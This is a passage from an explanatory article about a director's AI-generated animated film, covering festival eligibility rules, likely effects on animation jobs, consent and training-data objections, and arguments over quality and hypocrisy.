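Inquisitr lists Daniel Kwan, who directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once* with Daniel Scheinert, among London's fans but doesn't quote him. About five people did most of that film's visual effects, so it makes sense that Kwan might enjoy elaborate worlds made by a small crew. He may like London's shorts but have doubts about AI features, or he may not have seen this one.

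### Animation festivals

In November 2026 the Manchester Animation Festival in England announced that it would refuse films made with generative AI, starting with its 2027 edition. A film is ineligible if a generative model "creates or alters any part of its final moving image" (Gaur, 2026, *Annecy, Ottawa, Manchester Programmers Weigh In On GenAI*).

London's film would fail that test. The rule is stricter than the Academy's definition of animation, which concerns who created the movement. An animator who drew every frame by hand would still be ineligible at Manchester if they used a model to alter one background.

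The ban covers only the finished image. Read literally, it would let a studio use AI for early designs or storyboards, as long as artists redrew everything that reached the screen. Illustrators fear losing design jobs, among other work, so the rule protects the look of the films better than it protects the people who plan them. Filmmakers can understand the rule easily, but programmers may struggle to detect a small alteration that nobody admits to.

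Marcel Jean, artistic director of the Annecy festival in France, prefers to judge how a filmmaker used AI. He told Gaur that giving a computer commands to adapt a short story in the style of Studio Ghibli "is not animation". He also pointed out that experimental filmmakers took up AI early, as predecessors such as Stan VanDerBeek and the Whitney brothers had done with computers.

London might do reasonably well under Jean's approach. His crew did much more than type one command: they planned shots, recorded actors and recut the results. London also has his own style. Jean could still decide that the film isn't animation, and he didn't comment on it in Gaur's article.

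Chris Robinson, who runs the Ottawa festival in Canada, compared the present alarm to the reaction when computer animation arrived. "Everybody was freaking out" then, he said, but the art form changed and survived. He noted that animators had long used programs full of shortcuts. His view is close to London's argument that AI is a new form of CGI, though Robinson added that AI-generated work stands out for now.

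### Would the method cost jobs?

If a studio that normally employs 400 people on an animated film switched to a crew the size of London's, about 31, it would have to make about 13 films at once to employ as many people. Audiences are unlikely to want 13 times as many films, so if many studios switched, each would almost certainly employ fewer people.

London replies that AI lets the crew do things that "would be prohibitively expensive to do any other way". If he could never have raised the money for a conventional version, then making the film created about 31 jobs and eliminated none. This is a good answer for one independent film, but it applies much less to studios, which can afford animators and might use the same tools to stop paying them.

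Small crews have also made animated features without generative AI. The Latvian director Gints Zilbalodis made his first feature, *Away*, alone, and his next, *Flow*, with a small team. *Flow* won the Oscar for best animated feature in 2025. Both films have simpler worlds than London's, and *Flow* took over five years. It may therefore be fairer to compare London's crew with another independent team working for longer. The number of lost jobs then looks smaller, but the claim that such a film would have been impossible without AI is also weaker.

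London's account of the work gives animators a second reason for concern. He cites 60-hour weeks for a year as proof that the film took human effort. A union organizer would ask whether the crew got overtime, which American film unions have spent decades securing for their members. The published accounts don't include the crew's pay or terms.

Popular AI points out that a producer who can generate the physical part of a role may book actors for fewer days on set, but cautions that one film tells us little about how many jobs might change. Inquisitr quotes Steven Zeitchik, an editor at The Hollywood Reporter, describing a shift from "the human wielding the tool to maybe the machine driving the train". He thinks society has to decide where that is acceptable. London's crew still directed the work, but a studio under pressure to cut costs might employ fewer people to do so.

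### Consent and the training data

London has a strong answer to complaints about using actors' likenesses without consent. Grimes agreed to the use of her likeness, the other actors performed their own lines, and most of the characters are invented. Nobody has publicly claimed that the film copies an actor's face without permission.

Artists' more basic objection is to how video models were trained, before London's crew wrote a prompt. The models learn from enormous amounts of existing footage, and many animators, actors and photographers never agreed to have their work included. An invented creature on Niiro Cradle may resemble no earlier design, but the model could draw it only because it had learned from millions of pictures that people had already made.

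In the replies that Inquisitr and Camp quote, London discusses cost, craft and satire but doesn't address this objection. Defenders of AI commonly answer that human artists also learn from other people's work without asking. The comparison has some merit, since copying a general style has always been legal and London presumably has as wide a range of influences as any director. But no human can study millions of films and then supply images to every studio at once, and that scale is what threatens the livelihoods of the people who made the originals.

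The filmmakers could have answered the objection more directly by using only models trained on licensed material, or by naming the models and explaining what their makers had disclosed. Inquisitr and Popular AI do not report that they did either.

Under SAG-AFTRA's 2026 agreement, a producer who sells an outside company the right to train a publicly available generative model on its films must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the deal, including possible payment. The Association of Talent Agents' summary of the agreement doesn't mention a right for the union or individual actors to refuse. The clause covers only licensed training, so it gives actors no remedy under the contract against a technology company that copies films without permission.

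### Quality and the charge of hypocrisy

London concedes much of the complaint about quality. "Most AI stuff is going to be really bad," he told The Hollywood Reporter, in remarks that Inquisitr reprinted. He compared AI to SoundCloud, where anyone can upload music, and which also "enables some really bad music". He argues that people will make a lot of poor work with a cheap tool but can still make good work with it, so people should judge each film separately.

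People who call AI films slop often mean that careful work doesn't fix the problem. Figures from another AI-made film, *Hell Grind*, give some evidence of how much work can be involved. According to a newspaper's account of the production, quoted by The A.V. Club, the first 25 minutes required 16,181 generated clips of about 15 seconds each. The crew ended up with 253 shots, or one for every 64 clips. If all the clips were that long, there were about 67 hours of footage to review. The prompts averaged 3,000 words.

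The A.V. Club still considered the result slop, and mocked the crew's use of dimmer, more natural lighting to avoid the usual glossy AI look. Its writer is scornful of AI filmmaking in general, so the verdict isn't neutral. But even enormous effort in selecting clips can leave a hostile viewer unmoved. London's 60-hour weeks are therefore a better answer to people who think AI films take no work than to people who dislike how they look.

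The objections about quality and jobs are also in tension. If AI films stay bad, audiences will avoid them and studios will have little reason to replace their crews. A very good one, from London or someone else, would weaken the charge of slop but give animators more reason to fear for their work. A critic can consistently hold both views by arguing that studios will accept slightly worse films to save money.

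London answers the charge of hypocrisy by saying that he is "very aware of the irony and it is intentional". Satirists often use the medium they are attacking, and this film may even benefit from having been made with AI. An animator worried about work has a different complaint, which is that the film could persuade a studio that 31 people are enough to make a film, however brilliantly it mocks AI.
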